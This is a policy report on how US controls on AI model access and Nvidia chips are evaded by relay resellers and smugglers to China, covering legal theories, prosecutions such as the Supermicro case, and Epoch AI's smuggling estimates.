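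The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. It clearly covers the use of stolen keys, and Microsoft relied on it in its suit against Storm-2139. It is less clear whether the Act covers someone who opens an account and resells the access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Act, but that Power Ventures was liable for continuing after Facebook had told it to stop. A reseller who returns after a written warning may therefore face more legal risk than one the provider has never noticed. A broader interpretation would cover more resellers, but it could also criminalise a student who borrows a friend's account.

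Wire fraud is the use of electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. Using stolen cards or forged documents to buy access easily fits that definition. A reseller who pays in full but lies about its owners could argue that the provider has lost nothing. The Supreme Court weakened that defence in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), which held that prosecutors need not prove the defendant intended to cause financial loss if an important lie persuaded the victim to make the deal. Prosecutors would still have to show that access to a model counts as property, which seems arguable. No prosecution of a relay operator for wire fraud or unauthorised access appears to be public.

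Sanctions would work better against large companies than against relays. An article in Just Security recommends a phased response to Chinese companies that distil American models. The government could add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, and create a sanctions programme under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It could also add them to a list of Chinese companies whose shares Americans may not buy. Alibaba has a lot to lose from such measures, but an anonymous relay can reopen under another name. Sanctions on a few AI companies would also leave relays with their many other customers, who help to finance the market, as Lawfare notes.

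It is unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export under export law when the model stays on the provider's servers. From 2009, BIS generally treated remote use of software as a service, not an export. The Commerce Department nevertheless used export law to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. An essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that the department's letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also argues that Anthropic could plausibly have avoided the restrictions because the export regulations exempt widely distributed software.

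Sanctions law has a similar exception for "informational materials" that already exist. A relay might try to rely on it because it sells text, but a model generates each answer only after the customer asks for it.

The June order was directed at Anthropic rather than the people who resell its models, so lawful customers lost access too. A broader export rule on model access could have a similar effect, because the government can easily find and punish an American provider but not a relay in Beijing.

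Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that Washington is inconsistent because it defends American companies that train on the world's writing but calls it a "malicious attack" when Chinese companies train on the output of American models. This is a serious objection to punishing distillation as such, but it does not excuse using stolen cards or forged documents to get the output.

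### Whether controls only breed evasion

Qian argues that blocking access rarely stops determined users but raises their costs, which creates a profitable business for anyone who can lower them. China's internet censorship system, the Great Firewall, created a trade in virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a connection through another country, and identity checks have created one in forged and borrowed identities. Qian adds that a terrorist could plausibly use the same methods as a blocked programmer, although she describes no such case. The suppliers that provide relays with accounts also support other crimes, including phishing and loan fraud.

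An industry that helps people evade a control can exist even if the control stops most people. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in an experiment published in 2019, which gave Beijing university students free access to a tool for bypassing the Great Firewall. Only about half activated it, and free access alone did not lead students to read politically sensitive news. The experiment is only a rough guide to model resale, because programmers probably want Claude more than those students wanted foreign newspapers.

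Relays also make evasion much easier for casual users, because a specialist can pass a check once and share the cost among many customers. A $30 identity is a real obstacle to a student who wants a $20 subscription, but it costs each customer only a dollar if a relay splits the price among 30 of them.

The older markets suggest that controls raise costs, but the effect fades unless enforcement continues. Even if a relay's prices doubled permanently, its customers might not care much. A relay charging 10 percent of the list price could double its price and still be 80 percent cheaper than the provider.

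Even so, driving away casual users could hinder the determined ones, because casual users help pay for the relays and their requests help hide distillation. If casual users left, a distiller would have to pay more of the cost and would probably be easier to spot.

Controls also produce evidence that helps providers link accounts sharing the same phone numbers, cards or documents. Anthropic used network addresses and other records to connect distillation campaigns to three companies. Such records are much less useful for tracing one person behind a relay. If an agent paid somebody in Kenya to pass the identity check, the passport would identify that person, not the customer who wrote the prompt. The relay may know the customer's identity, but an American investigator has little chance of getting its records from Beijing.

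## How AI chips are smuggled, and how many

Relay operators can replace a banned account within hours, but chip smugglers have to move heavy servers across borders, leaving behind purchase orders, shipping records and serial numbers. American prosecutors have used this kind of evidence to bring several cases since late 2025, and they describe much the same route each time. At least two people and one company have pleaded guilty, but most of the details below about individual cases are still allegations.

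### From the order to the buyer

Smugglers first order the chips through a front company in the United States or a third country. Nvidia and the companies that build servers around its chips check their customers, and would refuse an unlicensed order that openly came from China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) identifies front companies in four federal cases. One had the name of an estate agency, and the US attorney in Houston described another as a shell with "virtually no assets or resources".

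The paperwork then names a false end user, the organisation that will supposedly run the chips. The paperwork has to satisfy the seller's compliance staff before the sale and customs officers during shipping. Prosecutors allege that shippers have also described advanced chips as generic computer parts.

Smuggled chips usually go first to a third country, most often in Southeast Asia, where a freight company repacks them and sends them on. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data for 2023 to 2025 and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips diverted to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of about $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of a single server.

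Brokers in China sell the chips fairly openly. Epoch AI cites a July 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation that found more than 70 distributors, and an August 2024 New York Times article that found nearly 100 shops claiming to stock restricted chips. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

Some of the final buyers are public institutions. C4ADS found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They paid $1.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip, as part of much larger contracts with companies that lacked the relevant credentials. Most of these institutions have ties to the government and the defence industry. The true number of chips is almost certainly higher, because the search covered only about six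 months and counted only chips named in a document.

### The Supermicro case

The largest prosecution involves Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips, though the company is not a defendant. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged its co-founder and board member, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang; and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. All three faced a charge of conspiring to violate export law, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and two lesser conspiracy charges.

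The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly told executives at a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as though for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives also prepared false records so that Supermicro's staff would approve the sales.

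Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That figure covers only those few weeks, although Dennis treats it as everything that Company-1 forwarded. According to the indictment, Company-1 had no capacity to store or use so many servers, and most of what it ordered for the defendants went to China. Prosecutors have not said how much that was in total.

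Prosecutors allege that the defendants hid the absence of the missing servers by staging thousands of non-working "dummy" replicas where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real ones. Supermicro's auditors saw some of these in August 2025. The same replicas were used again for a Commerce Department inspection, which AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates to December. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared for it by using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the replicas and their boxes, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers, presumably this one. An inspector who only compared serial numbers with a list might have missed the trick, which switching on a few machines would have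 exposed.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to the three original conspiracy counts and one count of obstructing justice. He did so under an agreement with prosecutors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, and a judge is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027. The agreement may require him to testify against the others, but its terms are not public.

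Liaw denies the charges and has left Supermicro's board. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reported that Chang had not appeared in court by the time of Sun's plea. Liaw's trial was due to start in November, but the court postponed it until March 2027, according to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. The delay came after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro, which could affect the defence. Supermicro has dismissed Sun and cut ties with Liaw and Chang. In August it said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme and it was working with investigators.

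Sun's plea establishes his own guilt. It is also strong evidence that somebody diverted servers and deceived inspectors, but a jury could still find that Liaw was not involved.

### Other cases in the United States and Taiwan

Earlier guilty pleas came from Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation that prosecutors in Texas made public in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had admitted smuggling and unlawful exports that October. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million of the funding came by wire transfer from China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison and was due to be sentenced in February 2026.

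The $160 million figure includes attempted smuggling, so it overstates the value of the chips that reached China. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips as having reached China, based on the plea agreement. At $30,000 each, they would be worth about $53 million, a third of that figure.

Prosecutors charged two other men in the Gatekeeper investigation, the owner of a New York technology company and the head of a Virginia IT firm whose parent company is in Beijing. The New York owner's workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The Virginia executive allegedly agreed to have inspectors keep quiet about the goods' destination. Neither man had been convicted when prosecutors announced the charges.

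A much smaller case began in Tampa, Florida. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reported that federal agents had arrested four men accused of sending chips from Alabama to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The front company was Janford Realtor. According to Dennis, prosecutors say the group received $3.89 million from China and exported 400 A100 chips before agents stopped it from exporting 50 H200s.

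In the newest American case, which is also one of the largest, agents arrested Greg Lui, owner of the Californian company EarthMade Computer, on 1 October 2026. The three-count indictment concerns more than $300 million worth of servers (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, with false documents that named acceptable buyers (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). Two shipping companies in Malaysia paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. These are accusations, and no plea or verdict appears to be public.

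Dennis counts 11 people charged and about $974 million worth of chips and servers across the Supermicro, Gatekeeper, Tampa and EarthMade cases. The sum combines goods that arrived, goods that agents stopped and, for Tampa, payments received. It leaves out a second indictment from March 2026, in which prosecutors accused two Americans and a Hong Kong national of conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia said these would-be smugglers received no chips from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

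On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people over the alleged illegal sale of 130 B300 servers to Chinese customers. According to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, the accused include Supermicro employees and a senior Nvidia manager whom prosecutors called the "central figure". This is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. At American prices, the servers would cost between $65 million and $78 million.

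### Adding up the alleged cases

Criminal cases show how particular shipments moved, but not how many chips reached China in total. Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of that total in April 2026, covering chips smuggled up to the end of 2025. It uses two methods, one starting from chips that went missing on their way to lawful buyers and the other from the brokers who sell smuggled chips in China. The two results should roughly match, because every smuggled chip has to leave lawful channels and then find a user.

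Smugglers deal in several kinds of chip, so Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e) based on how many 8-bit calculations they can perform per second. Its figures imply that an A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200 as about two and a half.

For the diversion half, Epoch AI collected public allegations from 2024 and 2025, using indictments and press investigations. They left out attempts that were known to have failed. The resulting 12 entries come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them make up almost nine-tenths of the computing power:

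| Entry | Chips | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | 39% |
| Ten other cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 | 11% |

In the Supermicro entry, Epoch AI assumes that all $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China, which is more than prosecutors have specifically alleged. Epoch AI corrects for this later.

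The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singaporean computing company, is weaker. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, and its Malaysian subsidiary then bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Most of these products came from the American branch of a Chinese company that was already under US sanctions. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips.

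Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 is the difference between those two numbers. Nobody has publicly traced those chips to China, and some could have been in storage, in transit or with another customer. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, which is a reason to investigate further but not evidence of where the chips are.

### How the detection rate drives the result

The list of cases contains some allegations that may be wrong, and it misses smuggling that nobody has exposed. Epoch AI therefore adjust the total in both directions. Leaving out the statistical details, the calculation is

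smuggled chips = alleged chips × share of the allegations that are right ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all smuggled computing power that investigators have found. If they have found a quarter of it, the total is four times the amount found.

Epoch AI discount the two big cases individually. They assume that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro's servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all 50,000 of Megaspeed's missing chips. They then reduce everything by about 20 percent, because indictments and news reports can be mistaken. Taking the middle of each range gives

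(141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100e

A little over half of the alleged 282,000 remains after the discounts. Dividing that by Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25 percent gives about 612,000. Epoch AI's own figure for the diversion half is somewhat lower, at 530,000, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The figures differ because the 612,000 uses midpoints, while Epoch AI ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a random value for each uncertain quantity, from distributions that need not be centred on the middle of the range.

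The simplified version shows how much depends on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Chips smuggled by the end of 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Changing this number alone produces almost all of Epoch AI's interval. This number also has the least direct evidence behind it, since it comes partly from studies of other crimes.

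The paper also reports the detection rate inconsistently. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent with a median of 25, while a note gives 10 to 60 percent with a median of 24.5. The difference hardly changes the central estimate of total smuggling, but the low end depends on which range the simulation used. Total smuggling would be a third higher at 60 percent detection than at 80 percent.

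The detection rate may also vary with the size of the scheme. If investigators are more likely to notice large schemes, they may already have found most of the biggest ones, and the many small deals that remain would add up to fewer chips than a single rate implies. But a carefully run large scheme could still be hidden, and one more on the scale of Supermicro would involve several times as many chips as all ten small cases combined. The total also depends on Megaspeed's missing chips. If none of them went to China, the simplified estimate drops from 612,000 to about 434,000.

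The EarthMade case is limited evidence that much smuggling stays hidden. It was not on the April list, although the alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024. If the charges are true, a $300 million scheme stayed out of public view for about two years after it ended. In one transaction described by Kovar, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. If all the servers in the scheme cost that much and held eight H100s each, $300 million would have bought about 8,500 chips, adding only 3 percent to the alleged total.

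### Counting the brokers in China

The resale half of the estimate multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells, a method Epoch AI took from Grunewald and Fist's CNAS paper on 2024. Epoch AI assumes that there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, when journalists reported fewer vendor counts. It assumes that each vendor sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, but allows for much larger vendors between April and July 2025, when the United States had halted H20 sales and the Financial Times reported more than $1 billion worth of smuggling.

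Some companies presumably arrange their own smuggling without a vendor. Epoch AI estimates that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through vendors and brokers, and scales up its result to include the rest.

A rough version for 2024 uses the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that could be several times higher or lower. That means about 75 vendors selling about 1,560 chips each:

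75 × 1,560 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

The full simulation allows for a few very large vendors, which raise the average above this. Its median estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The number of chips per vendor is by far the weakest input, because the top of its range is almost 60 times the bottom. Reporters can count shops and advertisements, but they mostly have to rely on vendors' own claims about how many chips they sell, and vendors have a reason to exaggerate to impress customers. Some chips may also pass through several vendors, and multiplying the number of vendors by the chips each one sells would count those chips more than once.

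### From two estimates to 660,000

Epoch AI combined its two estimates by repeatedly drawing a value from each and averaging the pair, with more weight on the diversion estimate. The median of these averages is about 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined estimate is closer to 700,000, even though it is weighted towards 530,000, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values. One very high draw from either distribution is enough to make the average high. For example, if one draw is 500,000 and the other is 2 million, even an average that leans towards the smaller number is well above both medians. The average is very low only when both draws are very low, so the bottom of the combined interval is higher than the bottom of either original interval.

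This makes the combined interval narrower, which is reasonable only if the two halves tend to be wrong in different ways. But five of the 12 entries on the diversion list also appear on the resale list, and both halves draw on journalism about the same market. If reporters missed an important part of the trade, both estimates would be too low. The uncertainty in the total is probably at least as wide as Epoch AI's interval.

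The median would be about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, comparable to what Elon Musk's company xAI had at the time. It matters much more as a share of what China had. Epoch AI say that the 282,000 H100e in alleged cases equal about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, which puts that legal and domestic supply at roughly 1.1 to 1.2 million. Using 1.2 million, smuggled chips supplied the following share of China's total:

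| Smuggled chips (H100e) | Share of China's computing power |
|---|---|
| 290,000 | 19% |
| 660,000 | 35% |
| 1.6 million | 57% |

Smuggling supplied between about a fifth and most of China's AI computing power, depending on the estimate. These figures cover only chips that physically entered China, so they exclude the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

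Grunewald and Fist estimated for CNAS that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, but considered anything from 20,000 to 800,000 plausible. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, used their figure for 2024 and projected the trade forward to 2025. Epoch AI compare the results with their own, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | uses CNAS | 169,000 |
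| Chips, 2025 | not covered | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | uses CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | not covered | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| H100e, both years | not covered | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch AI's chip counts are 24 to 30 percent higher than the others, but its estimates of computing power are about 54 percent higher in both years. Most of the remaining difference comes from the assumed mix of chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that H100s and H200s made up about 83 percent of smuggled chips, while CNAS assumed 67 percent, with a larger share of older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were B200s and B300s, while ChinaTalk expected more H100s.

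There is decent evidence that smuggling has shifted toward newer chips. The Supermicro indictment covers B200s that allegedly went to China from April 2025, and the Financial Times found that the B200 was the most sought-after model on the Chinese market that summer. Smugglers also have good reason to choose the most valuable servers, because space in a shipment is limited. The shift greatly increased the total computing power smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their combined computing power tripled.

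All three estimates agree within their margins of error, but they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and the CNAS method inspired Epoch AI's resale model. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, the mistake would carry over into the other two. Only the diversion half of Epoch AI's estimate adds new evidence.

### Missing exports in Malaysia's trade records

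In September 2026, Epoch AI looked for evidence of smuggling in Chinese and Malaysian trade records, which don't depend on indictments or vendors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises the result, and Epoch AI consider the gap of about $3.2 billion consistent with smuggling.

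A smuggler could easily create a gap like this. Smugglers have reason to disguise a shipment in Malaysia, where an honest export declaration might attract attention, but much less reason in China, where dealing in the chips is legal and the importer can describe them accurately. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport stopped 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) reports that the servers had been declared as computer components and were bound for another Asian country. If they had got through, Malaysia's statistics would not have counted them as servers.

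But two countries' records of the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons. Customs agencies commonly record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next. If a Malaysian factory sends ordinary servers to a distributor in Singapore, and the distributor sells them to China, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia. The two countries could also put the same machine in different categories, such as "servers" and "computer parts". Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may never enter the export figures. Importers also tend to include freight and insurance in the declared value, though that would explain only a small part of a sixfold difference.

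The country-of-origin rule could count against the smuggling explanation. If China applied it strictly, a server assembled by Supermicro in California and repacked in Malaysia should appear as an import from the United States. It would appear under Malaysia only if the importer declared the wrong origin or the Chinese figures are based on the last port of shipment instead.

Comparing the gap with earlier years and with other goods would help to separate these explanations. If differences in how the two countries keep records caused it, a similar gap should appear before October 2022, when the United States first restricted the chips, and in goods that nobody needs to smuggle. A gap that appeared only after that date, and only for servers, would be much harder to explain without smuggling.

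If the whole $3.2 billion did consist of smuggled servers, with the same prices and mix of chips as Epoch AI assumed for Supermicro, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e:

141,000 × 3.2 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 180,000

That is a little over a quarter of the 660,000, which is plausible for one country on the route. The number would be lower if importers had declared the marked-up price that smugglers charge. The same servers may also appear in Epoch AI's list of cases, so the trade gap is a check on the estimate and should not be added to it.

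### Nvidia's position

Nvidia does not appear to have published its own estimate. In 2025 it maintained that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", which Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* contrasted with the healthy black market for Nvidia chips in China. Nvidia's position is hard to defend after the guilty pleas from Hsu and Sun.

By March 2026 Nvidia was making a narrower argument, telling CRN that the second indictment that month showed its "due diligence process works well" because the would-be smugglers had failed its checks. That may be true of those three people, but the orders Nvidia refused don't show how many other smugglers succeeded. Many Nvidia chips also reach customers inside servers built by other companies. In the Supermicro case, Company-1 allegedly bought from Supermicro, so Nvidia could have checked its direct customer properly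 and its chips could still have ended up in China.

According to Patel, Nvidia has also repeatedly said that it cannot see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorised channels. If so, its earlier statement that there was no evidence of diversion is weak evidence about the size of the trade. Nvidia can make some checks, however. It catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, and one broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff had to visit to check that the servers had been installed.

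*NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) noted in October that American officials had reportedly found gaps in those checks. The Taiwanese indictment also raises the possibility that somebody inside Nvidia helped the smugglers. Even thorough checks can miss a scheme run by someone who knows what they are designed to detect. The manager has only been charged, and a single case would not show that the problem is common among Nvidia's staff.

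## What enforcement and rule changes have done to chip smuggling

BIS issues export licences and also investigates people who ship chips without one, and it has few staff for either job. Congress has given it an extra $44 million to stop illegal technology exports, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). The Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, which would double the number of people who work on export controls. That implies about 540 people work on them now, and they also have to deal with chipmaking machines, design software and the parts that end up in Russian missiles.

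### How officials and sellers check buyers

An end-use check is a visit to a buyer's premises to confirm that the goods are there and being used as promised. BIS agents and Singaporean police carried one out at Megaspeed in June 2025, according to a joint statement from the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department. Commerce had opened its inquiry in 2024, so Megaspeed had at least five months to move equipment. An inspection can also fail if the buyer prepares for it, as the relabelled dummy servers in the Supermicro case showed.

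Sellers' own checks have stopped some orders. In the case involving a company in Thailand, prosecutors say the group ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, 600 of them with controlled chips. One company's compliance controls blocked that order, Gerut reports, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed. But checking documents may prove little. In the group's messages, one man remarked that another company had a convincing website and financial records, and his partner allegedly replied that he had already faked theirs.

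*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, notes that Chinese firms operating in the United States can buy advanced chips freely. The offence is exporting them, so investigators may have nothing to charge until the chips leave the country.

American export rules apply to a chip wherever it goes, but breaching them may not be a crime in Taiwan or Singapore, so prosecutors there need a local offence. In the Taiwanese case over 130 B300 servers, prosecutors reportedly charged breach of trust, which means betraying the interests of an employer or client. It carries up to five years in prison under Taiwan's ordinary criminal code, compared with 20 years for the main charge in the Supermicro case. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly lying to server suppliers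 about who would use the equipment. A broker who deceived nobody might be hard to charge in either place.

### Inquiries that stalled

In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported that investigators at the Commerce Department had turned to the FBI because their cases were stalling inside the department. International Business Times' *Commerce Investigators Sent Nvidia Cases to FBI After Being Thwarted Within Department* (2026) adds that CBS's four anonymous sources described dozens of stalled investigations. A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the allegations "completely false". If the allegations are true, counts of criminal charges understate how much smuggling investigators have found, and a smuggler is less likely to be punished than detected.

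The best-known disputed case is Megaspeed. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Commerce's inquiry stopped suddenly. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) sets out the sequence. Nvidia's general counsel allegedly emailed BIS officials in August 2025, saying the head of BIS had permitted Nvidia to contact them about the case. The officials declined a meeting, and their boss told them to proceed "strictly by the book". Later that year, Commerce reportedly paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

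The joint statement says only that the Justice Department took the lead after the end-use check. A handover to criminal prosecutors would be an ordinary reason for Commerce to stop, so the timing does not prove that Nvidia's emails had any effect. The evidence of slow progress is stronger. Singapore asked for American help in September 2025 and says it got "limited information or assistance", and nobody had announced charges against Megaspeed by 1 December 2026.

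### What the cases have produced

| Result in AI chip cases | Total so far |
|---|---|
| Defendants charged in the United States | 17, in six investigations since January 2025 |
| Guilty pleas in the United States | at least two people and one company |
| Prison sentences | none widely reported |
| People charged elsewhere | nine in Taiwan, three in Singapore |
| Largest reported American seizure | more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, in Operation Gatekeeper |

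The figure of 17 comes from the Department of Justice, while Dennis counted 11 people in four cases. The Thailand case adds three people to Dennis's count, and an August 2025 case in California involving the company ALX Solutions adds two, making 16 people in six investigations. The official total may also include Hao Global, the company that pleaded guilty with its owner.

Sentencing has been slow. A judge was due to sentence Hao Global's owner in February 2026, but no one seems to have reported the outcome, and Sun's sentencing is not until September 2027. A defence lawyer told Gerut that most export investigations take years, so current inquiries may not lead to charges for several more years.

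Gerut reported in May 2026 that BIS had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the previous 12 months for illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China. Most of that total came from cases that did not involve chips. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, accounts for $252 million, twice the value of the $126 million in machinery it had shipped to China through a Korean subsidiary. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to pay $95 million to BIS, plus fines and forfeitures to the Justice Department, after employees passed its technology to a Chinese university with links to nuclear weapons research.

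Those two companies account for at least $347 million, or 83 percent of the total. That leaves about $73 million for everything else, and some of it is probably Cadence's payment to the Justice Department. Neither case involved smuggled AI chips. Both companies have American assets and reputations to protect, so BIS could collect from them in a way it cannot from a shell company in Malaysia. The joint statement claims an eighteen-fold increase in penalties since the Biden administration, but that figure covers export cases of every kind, so we can learn little from it about chips.

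Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At a rough average of $30,000 each, those chips would have cost $14 billion from the manufacturer. If all of the remaining $73 million came from chip cases, it would equal about 0.5 percent of that sum, or 0.9 percent with the Gatekeeper seizure included. The two figures don't cover exactly the same period, and more penalties will follow as cases finish. But smugglers typically charged a mark-up of 50 to 100 percent, so they have so far lost only a tiny fraction of what they made.

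### The H20 ban of 2025

In April 2025, the United States restricted the H20, the main Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could still buy legally, and it lifted the restriction in July. These changes created a natural experiment for testing whether closing a legal route causes smuggling. If it does, smuggling should have grown that spring and shrunk in the summer.

Chip smuggling into China may have risen while the H20 was banned. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of chips reached China illegally between April and July, and Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the ban ended. But nobody made a matching count for the three months before the ban. Epoch AI converts the newspaper's figure to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. Its own model estimates that smugglers moved around 52,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2024 (a third of that year's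 159,000), when the H20 was legal. The $1 billion figure alone therefore does not establish a rise, though it does not show a fall either, because an investigation will miss some sales that a model tries to include.

Better chips also arrived at the same time. More than half of the chips in the $1 billion were B200s, which sellers could not have supplied in quantity much earlier. Epoch AI reports that China had spent almost $18 billion on H20s, the equivalent of 220,000 H100s, before the ban. The cost of computing power on each route was therefore

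legal H20s: $18 billion ÷ 220,000 ≈ $82,000 per H100e

smuggled chips: $1 billion ÷ 44,000 ≈ $23,000 per H100e

On this measure, a smuggled B200 was about 3.6 times better value than an H20, even after the smuggler's mark-up. The comparison understates the H20's value, because its fast memory lets it run finished models better than its raw speed suggests. But a company that wanted to train a large model had good reason to buy smuggled B200s whether or not the H20 was legal.

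Other events that spring could have had the same effect. The AI Diffusion Rule, due to take effect on 15 May 2025, would have required licences for many shipments to Southeast Asia, so smugglers had a reason to hurry. The $510 million worth of servers in the Supermicro indictment allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May, through a scheme that began in 2024, before the H20 ban. Those shipments could account for about half of what the Financial Times found, but Epoch AI could not tell how far the two overlap.

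The second half of the experiment is even weaker evidence, because China restricted H20 imports soon after the United States allowed sales again, and legal sales never fully resumed. The early dip in demand for smuggled chips may only show that buyers were waiting for legal chips that did not arrive. Epoch AI considers it unclear whether smuggling then recovered.

The ban probably increased smuggling, though by an unknown amount, because it removed a large legal supply while demand remained. If Chinese companies bought H20s evenly over the five quarters before the ban, they spent about $3.6 billion and received 44,000 H100e each quarter. The smuggled chips would then have replaced just over 25% of the lost sales by value, but all of the lost computing power. Some of those chips would have been smuggled anyway, so on the newspaper's figures this is the most the ban can have added to smuggling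 during those months.

### Licensed H200s

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The Wire China noted that prosecutors made public the Gatekeeper case, in which the smuggled goods included H200s, on the same day.

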